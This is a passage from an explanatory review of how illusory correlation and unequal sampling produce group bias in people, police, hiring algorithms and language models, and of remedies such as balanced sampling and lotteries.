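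Field data on hiring have a similar limit. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants were for positions where the algorithm put their group at a legally significant disadvantage. But a disparity can exist without a feedback loop, and these figures don't show whether earlier rejections caused later ones.

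### Police officers and contact between groups

In 2007 Michael Smith and Geoffrey Alpert argued that illusory correlation may help explain police bias. Officers meet many members of minority groups as suspects and may come to link those groups with crime more strongly than the facts justify, without intending to discriminate.

The argument is a theory about officers, and testing it would require comparing each officer's estimates with the people that officer had stopped. It also fits Hamilton and Gifford's experiment only loosely, because an officer who patrols a minority neighbourhood sees members of that minority all day, so they are not rare in the officer's experience. Selective sampling fits better, because officers choose whom to stop and rarely learn about the people they leave alone.

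If small samples contribute to prejudice, more contact with a group should reduce prejudice toward it. Pettigrew and Tropp found that people with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, but this could also be because contact leads to friendship or because prejudiced people avoid contact. Avoidance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because studies that assigned people to have contact found stronger effects than surveys did. Even those studies can't separate the effect of a larger sample from the effect of friendship.

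### Errors that pass from people to machines and back

A learner can also inherit someone else's mistaken conclusions. Suppose assessors label 40% of a minority's acts and 30% of a majority's as bad, when the true share is 30% for both. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will reproduce their Δp of 0.10, although the true Δp is zero. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the same assessors labeled the test cases. The same problem would arise with clinicians who all believed in the same worthless signs.

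Text can also transmit errors by describing how people behave. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen how people had behaved in economic choices where the behaviour was clearly uninformative about their preferences. In four studies, the models still leaned towards what the people had done. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. A model trained on papers about illusory correlation might therefore show the effect because it is copying the participants described in them.

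Inherited associations are easy to trigger. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025), language-model agents rated how well other agents suited various jobs. When numbers identified the agents, the ratings were nearly uniform. When short descriptions replaced the numbers, an agent described as a 28-year-old man with glasses received a rating of 0.52 for data scientist, although the description mentioned no qualifications.

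People can in turn learn these errors from the machine. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with advice from a biased AI system. Those who received the advice made the same errors as the system, and kept making them after the advice stopped. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the task had clear rules, people could do it well on their own, and the system's mistakes were noticeable. The participants therefore had good reason to ignore the bad advice.

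Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how bias passes from people to an algorithm and back. In one task, people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, with a slight bias towards sad. A neural network trained on their answers amplified the bias, much as the image classifiers described earlier exaggerated the patterns in their training data. New participants who interacted with the network became more biased. People also learned from biased systems in several other tasks, including one with a widely used image generator.

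These experiments showed the loop directly, but in short tasks that researchers had designed to contain it. There is less evidence from working professionals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. In the paper's own study, warning people that the system could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they acquired.

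### Sampling more from the minority

To remedy a judgment based on too few cases, Costello and Watts propose looking for more evidence about the smaller group. If thirteen more minority acts with the same mix were added to the 39 statements, the rule of succession would give both groups the same estimated share of bad acts, 9/28.

To correct a false impression, the extra cases have to make the samples more equal. In Kutzner and colleagues' long experiments, people saw hundreds of cases in the original proportions and kept their false impression. Even equal samples may not be enough, because a gap remained in Toma City when people met ten partners from each group.

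Incentives can produce more equal sampling. Wu and colleagues offered their models a bonus for variety, equal to 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. Almost all the models then scored below the level of random hiring, although Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the town valued diversity, was less effective. Wu and colleagues note that if groups really differ in their success at a job, for instance because of education, rewarding variety can lower the number of successful hires.

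Sampling more from a small group can help or burden its members, depending on what sampling involves. An employer who tries out more applicants from the group gives them a chance at a job, whereas police who sample more from a minority stop and search more of its members. Suppose one person in ten in each group carries something illegal, and the police stop 260 members of the majority and 130 of the minority. To match the samples, the police would have to stop another 130 members of the minority, 117 of whom would be carrying nothing illegal.

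The additional stops could also strengthen the false association they are meant to correct. They would raise the number of recorded offences in the minority from 13 to 26, the same as in the majority. If the minority is half the size of the majority, anyone who divides offences by population will conclude that minority members offend twice as often. Dividing by the number of stops gives 10% for both groups.

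Police can equalise the samples by stopping fewer members of the majority, but they will then know less about everyone. They can also use evidence that requires no stops, such as surveys of crime victims. An easier option for an employer is to fill a small share of interview places by lottery. Some of those interviews will go to weaker candidates, but the employer will learn about people it would have ruled out based on past impressions.
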